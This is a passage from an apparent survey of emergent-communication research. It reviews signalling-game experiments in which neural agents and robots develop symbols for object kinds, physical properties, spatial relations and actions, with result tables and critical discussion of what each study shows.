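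In another test, they swapped which of two noise inputs was the target. The sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of pairs, which they take as a sign that the sender compares the two inputs. With a large vocabulary, this test isn't decisive, because a sender that described only the target would also change its symbol most of the time. But they report the same patterns for vocabularies as small as two symbols, where such a sender would change its symbol in only about half of the pairs if it used both symbols equally often.

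The symbols may have carried information about objects even though the agents also succeeded on noise. If animals tend to have larger values on the feature that a symbol is used to compare, the agents will use that symbol for animals more often, and purity will exceed chance. Someone who knew only the symbol could then make a reasonable guess about the kind of object, even though the code didn't name kinds.

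### Different pictures of the same thing

Lazaridou and colleagues had introduced the variant in which the sender and receiver see different pictures of the same kind of object so that the agents couldn't rely on details only one of them sees. If the target is a dog, the sender might see a Chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier. Purity rose only slightly, from 41 to 45% for the informed sender with 100 symbols and from 32 to 37% with ten. The agnostic sender won 92% of rounds with two symbols, far more than a fixed two-way division allows, so it was still comparing the pictures.

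The variant was also harder to learn than these results suggest. In the replication, only 19 of 100 runs reached 80% success. The variant also gives the agents a good deal of human knowledge, because the experimenter needs a label for every photograph to know which ones show the same kind of thing.

Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021), in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, do without the labels. They randomly alter the same photograph separately for each agent by cropping and resizing it, shifting its colours and blurring it. The agents have to agree on something that survives these changes.

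Their game was also much larger. The agents trained on 1.3 million photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, with 127 distractors and a vocabulary of 2,048 symbols. The sender saw only the target, so it couldn't compare the target with the distractors. The encoders started with random weights and learned only by playing the game. In some runs the two agents shared an encoder, and in others each had its own.

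| Altered views in training | Encoder | Success, familiar kinds | Success, 80 new kinds | Success on noise | Success on altered test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Separate | 91.2% | 90.8% | 43.4% | 1.9% |
| No | Shared | 92.8% | 92.7% | 84.7% | 0.9% |
| Yes | Separate | 81.5% | 72.0% | 0.8% | 65.6% |
| Yes | Shared | 82.2% | 73.7% | 0.8% | 64.4% |

A random guess is right 0.8% of the time. The agents that trained without altered views did better on ordinary pictures. They could also communicate about noise, and they failed almost completely when the test pictures were altered separately for each agent. Their symbols evidently depended on details, such as the brightness of particular pixels, that a crop or a colour shift destroys. Agents trained with altered views did no better than chance on noise.

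Dessì and colleagues also compared the symbols with the human labels, because passing the noise test doesn't show that symbols stand for kinds of object. They used normalized mutual information, which is the information that symbols and labels share divided by the average of their entropies, and ranges from 0 to 1. Agents with separate encoders scored 0.58 with altered views and 0.50 without them.

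A score of 0.58 indicates only a modest match with human kinds, because large vocabularies score well on this measure even when symbols are assigned at random. The sender used 2,042 symbols for about 50,000 test pictures, an average of about 24 pictures per symbol. If it had assigned symbols at random, those 24 pictures would show about 24 different kinds. Knowing the symbol would still narrow the possibilities from 1,000 kinds to 24, which the formula counts as shared information. A random code of this size would therefore score about 0.5. The agents with altered views scored clearly higher than that.

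A second measure is less affected by this problem. It takes pairs of pictures that share a symbol and averages how close their kinds are in WordNet, a large hierarchy of English nouns. Altered views more than doubled the score, from 0.08 to 0.18. The most frequent symbols often had easily recognised themes, such as birds on branches, dogs indoors or things that glow in the dark, but these themes didn't correspond to single English words. Such themes probably helped with new kinds of object, since a picture of an unfamiliar bird can still fit the theme of birds on branches.

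It is less clear how much communication contributed. Dessì and colleagues compared their agents with SimCLR, a method that trains a vision network to match altered views of the same picture, without labels or discrete signals. They sorted SimCLR's output into 2,048 clusters with k-means. These clusters, with scores of 0.59 and 0.18, matched human kinds about as well as the agents' symbols did. So it seems much of the match came from learning to ignore the alterations, which a network can do without a partner.

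The experimenters used no labels to choose targets or distractors, but they still gave the agents some information about kinds. By choosing to crop, blur and shift the colours of the images, they decided that position, sharpness and exact colour don't matter. The photographs also helped, because with 1,000 kinds in the collection, a random distractor almost always shows a different kind from the target.

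Agents did much better when they trained with more distractors. Those trained with one distractor found the target among 128 pictures only 7% of the time, compared with 82% for those trained with 127. Even with a single distractor, in the test on the new kinds of object, the first group won 87% of rounds and the second won 99%. Training with few distractors apparently leaves agents with a cruder code than they could have learned.

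### Sets of pictures instead of single ones

Mu and Goodman (2021), in *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*, argue that a game about one object gives agents little reason to communicate anything general. People want to warn their children about lions, including ones nobody has met yet, and not just about one particular lion. They compare three games:

- In the **reference game**, the agents see the same pictures, and all the targets are copies of one picture.
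- In the **set reference game**, the agents also see the same pictures, but the targets are different examples of one concept, such as several red triangles.
- In the **concept game**, the targets are again different examples, and each agent sees its own.

The receiver has to decide whether each picture is a target, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. One set of pictures shows coloured shapes, with ten targets and ten distractors per round. The other consists of bird photographs, with five targets and five distractors per round.

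The sender runs every picture through its encoder, averages the results separately for the targets and the distractors, and composes a message from the two averages. Averaging ten copies of one picture loses no detail, but averaging ten red triangles in different places tends to remove details such as position and keep the color and shape they share.

After training, Mu and Goodman tested the agents on all three games. The last column shows how well messages matched concepts in the reference game, measured by adjusted mutual information. This measure corrects for chance, so a random code scores about 0 whatever its size.

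| Pictures and training game | Success, reference | Success, set reference | Success, concept | Match with concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, reference | 98% | 56% | 50% | 0.04 |
| Shapes, set reference | 91% | 90% | 90% | 0.43 |
| Shapes, concept | 83% | 83% | 82% | 0.60 |
| Birds, reference | 91% | 64% | 56% | 0.05 |
| Birds, set reference | 85% | 84% | 75% | 0.14 |
| Birds, concept | 82% | 78% | 82% | 0.20 |

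Agents trained on single targets won nearly all of their own games, but their messages were almost useless for sets. Their senders produced many different messages for different pictures of red triangles, while a sender from the concept game usually produced the same one, which Mu and Goodman write as *deeee*.

The set reference game is particularly informative because both agents see the same pictures and could communicate about pixels, yet they learned a code that still worked when the receiver saw different examples. As the number of targets grew, similar concepts got more similar messages, for both shapes and birds.

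This change to the game supplies more category information than any other described so far. The experimenters chose members of a concept as targets and non-members as distractors, using logical formulas for the shapes and species labels for the birds. The theory of referential games predicts that choosing distractors by label makes signals follow the labels, so some match is unsurprising. For the birds, the match was weak, at 0.26 even in the concept game. Agents can often separate five birds of one species from the distractors by something simpler than species, such as size or colour, so they can do well without a signal for each species.

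The image games in *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* are these same three, which differ in how abstract the message has to be.

### How little information about categories is enough

In *The Emergence of High-Level Semantics in a Signaling Game*, Bernard, Mickus and Takamura (2024) investigated whether agents would still name kinds if the game gave them less information about which kinds there are. Each image shows a single cube or sphere on a grey background. The object is large or small, red or blue, at the top or bottom, and on the left or right. This gives 32 categories, and the agents trained on 22 of them. Images in the same category still differ in details such as the background shade, the lighting and the object's exact position.

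The sender sees one image, and the receiver chooses between a target and a distractor. The environments differ in how the program picks these two:

- In the **direct-signal environment**, the target is a different image from the same category as the sender's, and the distractor comes from another category.
- In the **indirect-signal environment**, the target is the sender's own image. The distractor still comes from another category.
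- In the **no-signal environment**, the target is the sender's own image, and the distractor is any image at all.

In the indirect environment, agents could win by communicating the background shade. Their only hint about categories is that the two candidates always belong to different ones.

Success in the game can't reveal which sort of code the agents use, so Bernard and colleagues defined two measures. Let $m$ be the message for image $I$, let $I'$ be another image from the same category, and let $D$ be an image from a different one. *Abstractness* is

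$$2\,p(I' \mid I, I', m),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the receiver gives to $I'$ when it has to choose between $I$ and $I'$. If the message doesn't help to separate the two images, the receiver is undecided, $p$ is 0.5 and abstractness is 1. If the message identifies the exact image, abstractness is close to 0.

*Category communication efficiency* is

$$p(I' \mid I', D, m),$$

the probability that the receiver chooses the image from the right category when the original isn't available. Both measures have to be high before one can conclude that the message is about the category. A message of pure gibberish has high abstractness, since it identifies nothing. A very detailed message can have high category efficiency, because images in the same category tend to look alike.

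The table gives medians over 40 runs:

| Environment | Category efficiency | Abstractness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct signal | 0.986 | 0.992 |
| Indirect signal | 0.992 | 0.853 |
| No signal | 0.771 | 0.511 |
| No signal, with adversary | 0.768 | 0.594 |

The indirect result surprised Bernard and colleagues, who had expected the agents to rely on low-level details. An abstractness of 0.853 means that the receiver gave the original image a probability of 57% and the other image from its category 43%, so the message contained little about the individual image. The agents quickly learned to identify individual images, but over 1,000 epochs of training their messages gradually shifted towards categories, although either kind of message would have won the game.

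Without the hint, the receiver gave the original image about 74%, and the messages also carried less information about the category. Yet the two environments are nearly identical. If the 22 training categories are equally common, a random distractor shares the target's category in only one round out of 22. Agents that communicated only the category would win about 98% of rounds in the no-signal environment, so the few same-category rounds seem to have a large effect. This may be because agents with a category code would keep losing those rounds, and learning concentrates on errors. Training time could also explain part of the gap, because the no-signal agents trained for only 200 epochs, but Bernard and colleagues report that longer training made little difference in preliminary runs.

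They then tried to supply the missing pressure without using categories. A third agent, the adversary, receives the sender's message and draws an image meant to fool the receiver, which now has to tell the target from both the real distractor and the forgery. If the message means "pale grey background", the adversary can draw one, and the receiver can no longer rely on the shade alone. This is meant to make the receiver look for features that are harder to forge, and to reward the sender for communicating them.

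The receiver would easily spot a forgery if the real images lacked the flaws of a computer-drawn image, so the program also passed the real images through a network that redraws them. Many of the adversary's drawings were still poor, but they often had the right background.

Abstractness rose from 0.511 to 0.594, an increase unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.02), while category efficiency stayed about the same. The adversary therefore removed some detail about individual images without adding information about categories overall. The receiver still preferred the original image by more than two to one. The gain is small for a complicated procedure, but the procedure required no category information to choose targets and distractors.

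Bernard and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the images, but it only made training less reliable. Pixel noise leaves a picture's overall brightness and colour almost unchanged, so agents can still use them. The altered views that succeeded included colour shifts, which make those cues unreliable.

### Larger tests with photographs

In 2025 and 2026, researchers studied these questions using more varied photographs, usually with a pretrained encoder. In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) used 117,000 pictures of everyday scenes from MSCOCO. Both agents shared an encoder trained on ImageNet labels, so human categories were available from the start. The experimenters also used labels to choose the nine distractors in three of their four games.

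The researchers translated the messages into English with a system that was never given a message paired with its caption. They then used BLEU, a standard measure in machine translation, to score how closely the translations matched the wording of human captions.

| Distractors | Success among ten pictures | Share of symbols used | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same category as the target (another giraffe) | 70.5% | 56% | 7.4 |
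| Same broad category (a cow) | 77.4% | 73% | 6.1 |
| Random | 80.2% | 68% | 6.9 |
| Other categories, one picture from each | 78.4% | 66% | 9.2 |

Messages were easiest to translate when the distractors came from other categories, which fits the idea that such distractors encourage agents to name kinds. When the distractors came from the target's own category, naming the kind was useless, and Levy and colleagues suspect that the agents used angle, background and object size instead. But these messages were still easier to translate than those from the game with random distractors. Levy and colleagues attribute this to a simpler and more predictable code, so a good translation score doesn't necessarily mean that messages name kinds.

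The translations often captured the main object or theme but sometimes added things that weren't there, such as a computer mouse. On a separate measure of how well a text fits its picture, translations of random messages scored 0.15, translations from the best game scored 0.19, and human captions scored 0.29. The best game therefore closed less than a third of the gap between random messages and human captions.

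Agents also succeeded without easily interpretable messages in a test by Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026), in *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*. The researchers cropped photographs so that each showed one of nine kinds of object: man, woman, person, bear, cat, giraffe, pizza, plate or wheel. Populations of ten senders and ten receivers succeeded in about 95% of rounds. But pictures with similar human-annotated attributes didn't get similar messages, and topographic similarity was practically zero.

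This is good evidence that the messages weren't built from parts for attributes such as colour and age. It is weaker evidence about whether they named kinds of object, because a code with an arbitrary message for each kind would also have a fairly low score. Vanderplaetse and colleagues found some regularities with a program that looks for symbols shared by all messages about pictures with a given attribute. In one sender's code, a particular combination of symbols was associated with skateboarding.

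The populations in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* also played with MSCOCO photographs. Their encoder, DINOv2, had learned without human labels, and the program drew the ten pictures in each scene at random, so neither the encoder nor the choice of pictures supplied labels. The agents won 96.5% of rounds, although about 33 words accounted for 95% of their word use. If each picture always got the same word, 33 words would allow a success rate of only about 87%, so the choice of word must have depended partly on the other pictures in the scene, as with the celebrity faces.

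Toquebiau and colleagues also tested senders that choose a word by how well it fits the target, ignoring the distractors. Success on these photographs fell to 9.7%, no better than guessing among ten. Yet agents can communicate about photographs without the sender comparing them. The senders of Dessì and colleagues never saw the distractors, and their receivers still found the target among 128 pictures about 80% of the time. Those agents had a vocabulary of 2,048 symbols instead of 100, and their senders learned from the receiver's exact error. Toquebiau and colleagues' senders learned only from whether communication succeeded, and seeing the distractors may have made that much easier.

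## Signals for properties, spatial relations and actions

A kind such as "dog" sorts whole objects, while a property such as "heavy" applies to some dogs, some stones and some chairs, so a signal for it has to group things that look quite different. A spatial relation needs two objects. The same cup can be left of the plate and right of the glass, so an agent can't tell whether "left" applies from the cup alone. An action unfolds over time, and a recording of someone clearing a table has no marks where "reach" ends and "lift" begins.

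There is fair evidence that agents can develop signals for properties, some for relations and very little for actions.

### Properties that no single picture shows

In *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties*, Kaszyński (2026) tested whether agents that had watched a video could communicate about properties that a photograph can't show, such as how bouncy a ball is.

A program simulated a ball that slides down a ramp and bounces on the ground. Elasticity and friction each took one of five values, giving 25 combinations. There were 12 videos of each combination, with random ball colours, lighting and starting positions. Each round used two videos. For each video, a sender received the output of the image encoder DINOv2 and sent two symbols, each from a set of five. The receiver got both messages and had to decide which ball was more elastic and which had more friction.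 Kaszyński kept five combinations for testing, chosen so that every elasticity and friction value still appeared in training.

In 43 of 80 runs, one symbol came to stand for elasticity and the other for friction. The agents in these runs were right about 79.3% of the unseen combinations. In the other runs, both symbols carried a mixture of the two properties, and accuracy was 75.9%, so using a separate symbol for each property helped only a little.

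Kaszyński then fixed one sender with a tidy code and trained new receivers to judge whether ball A's elasticity was higher than ball B's friction, a comparison the sender had not been trained on. The receivers were right 93.8% of the time. Blanking the symbol for A's elasticity or B's friction lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points, while blanking either of the other two symbols lowered it by less than three. This is good evidence that each symbol carried mainly one property.

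With four senders per video, each seeing two of its eight frames, all 80 runs produced a tidy code and success rose to 98.3%. Kaszyński attributes this to the number of senders and not to the longer messages, because a single sender with four symbols reached only 87.1%. But four senders with two symbols each transmit eight symbols, which allows 390,625 different messages, against 625 for the single sender, so message length may still be part of the explanation. A network that compared the videos directly, without any messages, reached only about 90%. Since messages can't contain more information than the videos, that network's score was evidently not a true upper limit.

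Kaszyński writes that nobody told the agents that elasticity or friction exist. The agents received no labels, but the receiver's two questions were about these properties, and the senders' encoders started with weights from a network trained to answer the same questions. The agents still had to work out how to divide each scale and which symbol to use for which property. Because each property had only five values, the experiment can't show where they would put a boundary on a continuous scale.

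A further test used real footage of objects hanging from a spring, with masses from 0.1 to about 270 grams. The agents used V-JEPA 2, a network pretrained on video, as their encoder. They correctly judged which of two unfamiliar objects was heavier 85.6% of the time, compared with 72.9% for agents that received a single frame. From a message, a classifier could tell which of five mass ranges the object belonged to 69.9% of the time (chance was 20%), but could identify the material only 15.4% of the time (chance was 11%). Like the word "heavy", these signals therefore grouped objects by mass and carried almost no information about material.

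This finding is also relevant to a puzzling result from the ramp experiment, where a classifier that received one message could hardly tell how elastic the ball was (23%, with chance at 20%). Kaszyński concludes that the messages express comparisons and not absolute values. But each message describes only one video, so it can't compare that video with the other. The receiver can tell which ball is bouncier only if each message carries some information about how bouncy the ball in its video is. The low score is more likely due to a problem with that particular classifier.

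The choice of encoder limited what the agents could communicate. In videos of two identical-looking balls colliding, the agents had to compare mass ratios, which show up only in how fast the balls move afterwards. With four senders, success was 87.4% for V-JEPA 2 and 77.7% for DINOv2, which processes each frame separately. On the ramp, DINOv2 did slightly better.

### Describing a property and naming a class

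Kaszyński also compared properties with kinds, using the same encoder and the same pictures from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. In one game, the receiver had to pick the picture of the right class from five candidates. The agents trained on 80 classes and then played with 20 new ones. In the other games, the receiver compared two pictures on continuous properties such as brightness, saturation and edge density.

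| Task | Success | Chance, as published |
|---|---|---|
| Class, unseen classes | 27.5% | 20% |
| Class, nearest neighbour on the encoder's output, no messages | 50.2% | 20% |
| Two properties | 75.9% | 50% |
| Six properties | 40.5% | 1.6% |

The published chance levels are not quite consistent. The 1.6% for six properties is the probability of guessing all six comparisons correctly. Calculated the same way, chance for two properties is 25%, which would make the 75.9% more impressive.

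The nearest-neighbour result shows that the encoder's output contained useful information about the new classes, but the messages lost most of it. According to Kaszyński, this is because the agents memorised a code for each training class, so they had none for a new class. But a given level of brightness appears in pictures of every class, so a signal for it still works on pictures of unfamiliar classes.

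The explanation is plausible, but the class game tested the agents on unseen classes, while the property games used only properties from training. Agents can also succeed with new kinds, as those of Dessì and colleagues usually did. Their code may have extended better because their game never required them to name a class.

### Breaking pictures into concepts

To describe a picture with several properties, agents need a signal for each property and a way to combine the signals. In *CTD*, Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2026) teach agents the individual signals before the combinations, a method they call "Composition through Decomposition".

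In the Decompose step, the sender sees several targets that share exactly one concept, such as a blue circle and a blue square. It averages their encodings, as Mu and Goodman's senders do, and looks up the result in a codebook, a learned list of vectors that serve as its symbols, and sends the closest one. Training adjusts the codebook with the loss

$$\|\mathrm{sg}[z]-w\|^2+\beta\,\|z-\mathrm{sg}[w]\|^2,$$

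where $z$ is the encoding, $w$ is the closest codebook vector and $\mathrm{sg}$ means that the program treats the term in brackets as fixed. The first part moves the codebook vector towards the encoding, and the second moves the encoding towards the codebook vector.

As in k-means, each encoding goes to the nearest centre, so the categories are convex in the encoder's space by construction. But here training moves the encodings as well as the centres, because the encoder also learns.

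In the Compose step, the agents play a game in which the target has several concepts, and the sender describes it with several symbols from the same codebook. The test combinations never appear in training. The table gives success and, in brackets, how well symbols and concepts match under the best one-to-one pairing.

| Pictures | Compose only | Decompose only | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes | 26% (47%) | 81% (100%) | 99% (100%) |
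| Pairs of handwritten digits | 41% (58%) | 89% (96%) | 81% (95%) |
| QR codes | 98% (17%) | 48% (52%) | 95% (17%) |

The middle column shows that agents which had named only one concept at a time could describe new combinations without further training. For digits, further training made them slightly worse.

The QR codes are a useful control because each one encodes five attributes in a pattern where no visible part corresponds to any attribute. Agents reached 98% success on them with symbols that hardly matched the attributes.

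Carmeli and colleagues helped their agents a great deal. They chose the target sets from their own list of concepts, and matched the number of symbols to the number of concepts on the list and the message length to the number of concepts in the description. The target sets seem to matter most. In a symbolic version of the game, when the Decompose step used one target instead of two, the match between symbols and concepts became nearly random. The results were much weaker on photographs of everyday scenes with 80 labelled kinds of object. As a next step, they propose having the sender form target sets without supervision.

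People can describe properties more subtly than any of these codes can. *Language strategies for the domain of colour* (Bleys, 2015) reports that people would use a single colour term for only about 15% of colour samples, and describe the rest with expressions such as "greenish", "blue-green" or "dark blue". Bleys built agents that can use each of these patterns. Populations of agents also invented and coordinated their own terms for two of the patterns, plain colour names and degrees of membership like "greenish". Bleys gave the agents the patterns in these runs, but in others a program generated them by combining simpler operations.

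### Finding the part of a signal that carries a property

When nobody has tied symbols to concepts in advance, a researcher has to find out afterwards which part of a message means what. The method in *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* does this by repeating three steps on a list of messages and their meanings:

1. Count how often each piece of a message occurs together with each piece of meaning.
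2. Select the pair with the highest mutual information, that is, the pair in which the presence or absence of one reveals most about the other.
3. Delete that pair wherever it occurs, and start again with what is left.

Suppose the agents send *s* for a square, *st* for a square with a cross in it and *ct* for a circle with a cross in it. The symbol *t* occurs exactly when there is a cross, so the program can pair *t* with the cross and delete both. This leaves *s* for each of the two squares and *c* for the circle. Deleting explained pairs keeps the program from counting the same evidence twice.

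The method found some unexpected vocabulary in Mu and Goodman's picture games. In the concept game, where each agent sees its own examples, a single symbol meant "circle", but other pieces of messages meant "not grey", "not blue" and "green or yellow". The game's concepts included such combinations, so the agents had reason to mark them. Many pieces were longer than one symbol, so one can't treat each symbol as a word.

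It also shows that the game affects how much the signals for a meaning vary. When agents communicated about a single picture, the signals for a typical meaning were as varied as eight equally common synonyms, compared with about two in the concept game.

The program's main limitation is that somebody must first split the meanings into a list of properties, and it can match signals only to properties on that list. In a test on human picture captions, the labels for the pictures covered objects such as people, ties and tables but not brides, and the program matched the word "bride" with the pair "dining table" and "tie". If agents had a signal for something their experimenter hadn't thought of, the program could mistranslate it in a similar way.

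### Relations between two objects

Feng, An and Lu (2023), in *Learning Multi-Object Positional Relationships via Emergent Communication*, gave agents pictures of two shapes. Five shapes and four relations (right, top right, top and top left) made 100 combinations, and the agents trained on 80 of them. Each message had six symbols from a vocabulary of five. In the test, the receiver chose among 20 candidates.

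The experiment compared three ways of choosing pictures. In the first, each combination had a single fixed picture. In the second, each combination had many pictures, but both agents saw the same one. In the third, each agent saw its own picture of the combination, with the shapes in different places, sizes and orientations. Only the third produced a code that worked when the two agents saw different pictures, with a success rate close to 80% on unseen combinations, compared with 5% by chance. In that condition, the agents had to communicate the relation between the shapes because the exact position of either shape was useless to the receiver.

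It is unclear how much of that 80% depends on the relation. If the 20 test candidates were the 20 held-out combinations, drawn at random, a receiver that knew only which two shapes to look for would be right about 57% of the time. A receiver that also knew which shape came first in the relation, but not the direction, would be right about 75% of the time. In a more convincing test, Feng and colleagues trained a new network to identify the unseen combination from the message alone. It succeeded 90.8% of the time, compared with about 32% with the other two kinds of training.

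The messages were also useful in a new task. A sender described a target picture, and a new receiver had to push two objects around a three-by-three grid until they stood in the right relation. The receiver learned this almost as fast as one that was told the relation directly. A receiver given the target picture's pixels instead of a message never learned the task.

Like the other picture generators, this one supplied the categories. It based every picture on one of four relations, which also determined which candidate was correct. The agents learned to recognise "top" and "top right" across many pictures, but they didn't choose to divide directions into four.

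Robots have come closer to making that choice. In *The evolution of grounded spatial language*, Spranger (2016) begins with the German phrase for "the block to the right of the box from your perspective". It contains a relation (right), a landmark (the box) and a viewpoint (yours). Two robots facing each other can agree on what "right" means and still pick different blocks if they assume different viewpoints. To communicate successfully, agents therefore need to agree on the viewpoint as well as on how to divide space into directions.

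Spranger's humanoid robots work with three types of spatial relation. Words like "near" depend on distance, words like "left" on direction from a landmark, and words like "north" on a direction fixed by the surroundings. Languages divide these relations differently. For example, Spanish has three basic distinctions of distance and German has two. In some experiments, one robot taught another an existing set of terms, and in others a population of robots invented its own.

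The teaching experiments in *Grounded Lexicon Acquisition* (2016) began with one type of spatial relation and later covered several at once. The learner worked directly on continuous spatial measurements. In the final versions, its program made no assumptions about which type of relation it would learn.

Spranger also had populations settle on landmarks and viewpoints, and studied how the surroundings affected which strategies succeeded. Agents may all measure from one landmark if it is prominent, or they may invent markers for referring to many different landmarks. This kind of agreement is more demanding than what the colour agents needed. But the robots started with programs for measuring distance and direction, so they had to find categories within the types of measurement the experimenter had provided.

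### Actions

There is very little evidence on actions. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, a robot study from 2025, notes that earlier work on the evolution of robot language considered only names for objects, and that verbs are "much less explored". Bailey and colleagues list 34 main studies, of which only three used an interactive environment where agents carry out a task more complex than an ordinary signalling game.

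One difficulty with signals for actions is deciding what makes two actions the same. *Lost in Reconstruction* (2026), a study of robots that follow human instructions, examined 27,271 recordings labelled with 17 verbs. Knowing an action's outcome added 0.282 bits of information about the verb when the movement was already known, and knowing the movement added 0.059 bits when the outcome was already known. Movement mattered most for verbs whose outcomes can look alike. An agent rewarded only for outcomes would therefore have little reason to develop some of the distinctions that human verbs make.

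**Actions from a list.** In *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, Mordatch and Abbeel (2017) put agents on a continuous plane with coloured landmarks. The agents could move in any direction and turn their gaze, and at each step they could send one symbol from a vocabulary of up to 20. Each agent had a private goal, such as getting another agent to go to the red landmark. The other agent couldn't see this goal, so the first had to communicate it.

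The agents developed symbols for the landmarks' colours and for the actions. With two agents, the sender typically sent the symbol for "go to" before the colour, which let the receiver start moving towards the middle of the landmarks while waiting to learn which one was meant. *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (2023) cites this as a case where the time actions take affects the structure of messages. Mordatch and Abbeel report no fixed order in games with three agents, so the effect was not general.

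Although movement was continuous, the actions came from a list of three: go to a location, look at a location, or do nothing. Each agent received a goal that already separated the action, the location and the agent who should carry it out. Training also rewarded agents for guessing each other's goals, which favoured messages that revealed these parts. The agents therefore had to name the actions but did not have to discover them. When the environment had only one type of action, no symbol for it emerged.

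*Intrinsically Motivated Compositional Language Emergence* (2020) tested whether agents trained on the commands "pull", "push" and "push twice" could carry out "pull twice". The test measured their ability to combine signals for actions that the task had already defined.

*How Experience of the Body Shapes Language about Space*, by Steels and Spranger, is the clearest attempt to let agents discover actions, in this case postures of their own bodies. In its Action Game, one humanoid robot asks another to adopt a posture and watches the result. If the posture is wrong, the first robot demonstrates the right one.

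A robot learning such words must also connect its own posture, which it senses through its joints, with another robot's posture, which it sees through a camera. In one version of the experiment, the robots learned this connection by watching themselves in a mirror. Ten agents then agreed on names for ten postures within about 2,000 games. In another version, without a mirror, five agents learned both the connection and names for five postures through the game alone, which took about 4,000 games, or 1,600 per agent. Like the colour agents, these agents formed their categories partly through communication.

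In both versions, the experimenters chose the postures and moved the robots' limbs into them. In a later version, the robots instead made random movements in front of a mirror and recorded 86 measurements of their joints and what they saw. K-means then divided these recordings into groups, each with a typical member, and the robots agreed on names for the groups by playing the game.

Here the agents did discover their categories, although K-means requires somebody to fix the number of groups. All the robots also had the same body, which would have made it easier for them to find similar groups independently. The groups divide the space of body positions and sensations, so they are closer to "sitting" than to "sitting down". The method doesn't detect when one movement ends and another begins.

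The robots later used the same words for objects, categorising a cone as standing and a block as lying because their outlines resembled those of robots in these postures. The population's success rate didn't drop when it switched from postures to objects. A category learned from the body thus became a property of objects, as also happens in some human languages.

In *Emergent Action Language on Real Robots* (2012), Steels, Hild and colleagues later studied commands that involve an object, such as "pick up the red block". To follow these, a robot must also identify the object and understand its role in the action. Object categories are linked to actions too, since the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people make similar movements when they use objects of the same everyday kind.

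None of these experiments gave agents a continuous recording of movement and let them decide where each action starts and stops. Video encoders such as V-JEPA 2 now make such an experiment more practical, but so far Kaszyński has used them to study properties of objects. Whether two agents would divide the same recording into the same actions is still an open question.

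## How signalling and perception change each other

Many of the neural agents described so far used an encoder that stayed fixed during the game, and often both agents had the same one. An experiment can't show whether signalling changes how an agent represents what it sees if the encoder is fixed, or how hard it is for agents that see differently to agree if they share an encoder. Steels and Belpaeme's agents did change their colour categories through naming, but in their main experiment they all measured colour the same way.

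### From perception to signals

Ohmer, Marino and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual Influence between Language and Perception in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, tested both directions of influence in one referential game. Each picture shows one object in a coloured room. The object has one of four colours, one of four sizes and one of four shapes, which makes 64 kinds, while the walls, floor and orientation vary. The sender sees one picture, and the receiver must find another picture of the same kind of object among three candidates. Messages consist of three symbols from a vocabulary of four, so there are as many possible messages as kinds.

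Each agent's encoder had first learned to classify the 64 kinds. Normally, the training target for a picture gives the correct class a weight of 1 and all others 0. To make an encoder sensitive to colour, the experimenters moved some of this weight to other classes of the same colour:

$$\mathbf{y} = (1-\sigma)\,\mathbf{y}_0 + \sigma\,\mathbf{y}_r,$$

where $\mathbf{y}_0$ is the usual target, $\mathbf{y}_r$ spreads its weight evenly over the other classes of that colour, and $\sigma$ is 0.6. For a tiny red cylinder, the correct class gets 0.4 and each of the other 15 red classes gets 0.04. The encoder learns to represent red things as similar, yet still picks the right class more than 97% of the time. In the same way, the experimenters gave other encoders a bias for size, for shape, or for all three attributes equally.

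Even the unmanipulated encoder was strongly biased towards colour. Similarity between its representations had a rank correlation of 0.63 with similarity in colour, but only 0.10 with size and 0.06 with shape. Ohmer and colleagues suspect that colour is easy to extract because images consist of separate values for red, green and blue. This might also explain why agents in an earlier pixel game named colours and ignored shapes, although naming shapes would have earned the same reward.

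With the encoders frozen, the agents mostly communicated about the attributes they had a bias for. The experimenters measured how much of the uncertainty about an attribute $a$ the message $M$ removed,

$$1 - \frac{H(a \mid M)}{H(a)},$$

where $H$ is entropy. When both agents had the same bias, this averaged 0.87 for favoured attributes and 0.47 for the others.

The game allowed such preferences. A receiver that knew one attribute of the target perfectly would win about 78% of rounds, and a receiver that knew two would win about 95%. The pairs won between 91 and 97%, so they could neglect an attribute and still win almost as often. Their encoders largely determined which attribute they neglected.

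In mixed pairs, the sender's bias mattered more than the receiver's. When an agent with the balanced encoder played with an unmanipulated agent, the two communicated mainly about colour, presumably because the more flexible agent adapted to its partner.

### From signals to perception

Ohmer and colleagues then let the encoders learn during the game, but kept training them on classification too so that they wouldn't lose everything irrelevant to the game.

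In one set of runs, an unmanipulated receiver learned the fixed language of a trained sender. If the language was mostly about shape or size, the receiver's encoder became more sensitive to that attribute and less sensitive to colour. The receiver's representations also became more like the sender's, except where both had favoured colour from the start. The same happened when the two agents developed a language together.

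Playing the game also made the unmanipulated encoder more balanced. Its correlation with similarity across all three attributes rose from 0.44 to an average of 0.52 when the agent learned a fixed language. The correlation reached 0.54 when the agent helped to create the language as the receiver, and was higher still when it did so as the sender. Partners with a shape bias raised the correlation more than unmanipulated partners did (0.558 against 0.525), probably because the encoder represented shape worst.

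This improvement was measured against the encoder before the game, so some of it may come from the extra practice in classification. In control runs without that practice, the encoders still shifted towards the attributes in the messages, but the overall correlation no longer improved, so signalling alone did not make perception more accurate overall. This fits Bouchacourt and Baroni's finding that agents trained only on the game lost much of the structure in their input.

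The effect is probably weaker in people. Ohmer and colleagues point out that human vision also has to guide movement, so it keeps information irrelevant to naming.

They also examined which encoders would persist if agents that communicated more successfully were more likely to survive or be copied. They trained every combination of encoder types 20 times, with the encoders frozen, and used the average success as the payoff. A type is evolutionarily stable if any newcomer of another type does worse with members of the population than they do with each other. Only the balanced type was clearly stable, although the margin was small, with balanced pairs winning 96.8% of rounds and unmanipulated pairs 95.9%.

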